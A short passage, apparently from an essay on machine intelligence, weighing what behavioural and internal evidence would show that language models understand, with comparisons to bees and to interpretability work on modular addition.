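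Several of the arguments above meet this demand. Wu's table lists what further evidence each claim needs, and researchers could test models for the insights that Gupta and Pruthi consider missing. Fenoglio doesn't meet it, because he rules out behavioural evidence from the start. But his subject is a system's standing in a human practice, and a system could lack that standing and still be intelligent in Gilestro's sense.

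Even under a single standard, the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. A language model may have read thousands of descriptions of experiments with balls, while a bee that chooses the nearer ball has read none, so it is reasonable to ask for new problems and for tests of the model's internal activity. But it is unreasonable to call a success mimicry when the problem was new and researchers have found the method that produced the answer, as they did with addition modulo 113.
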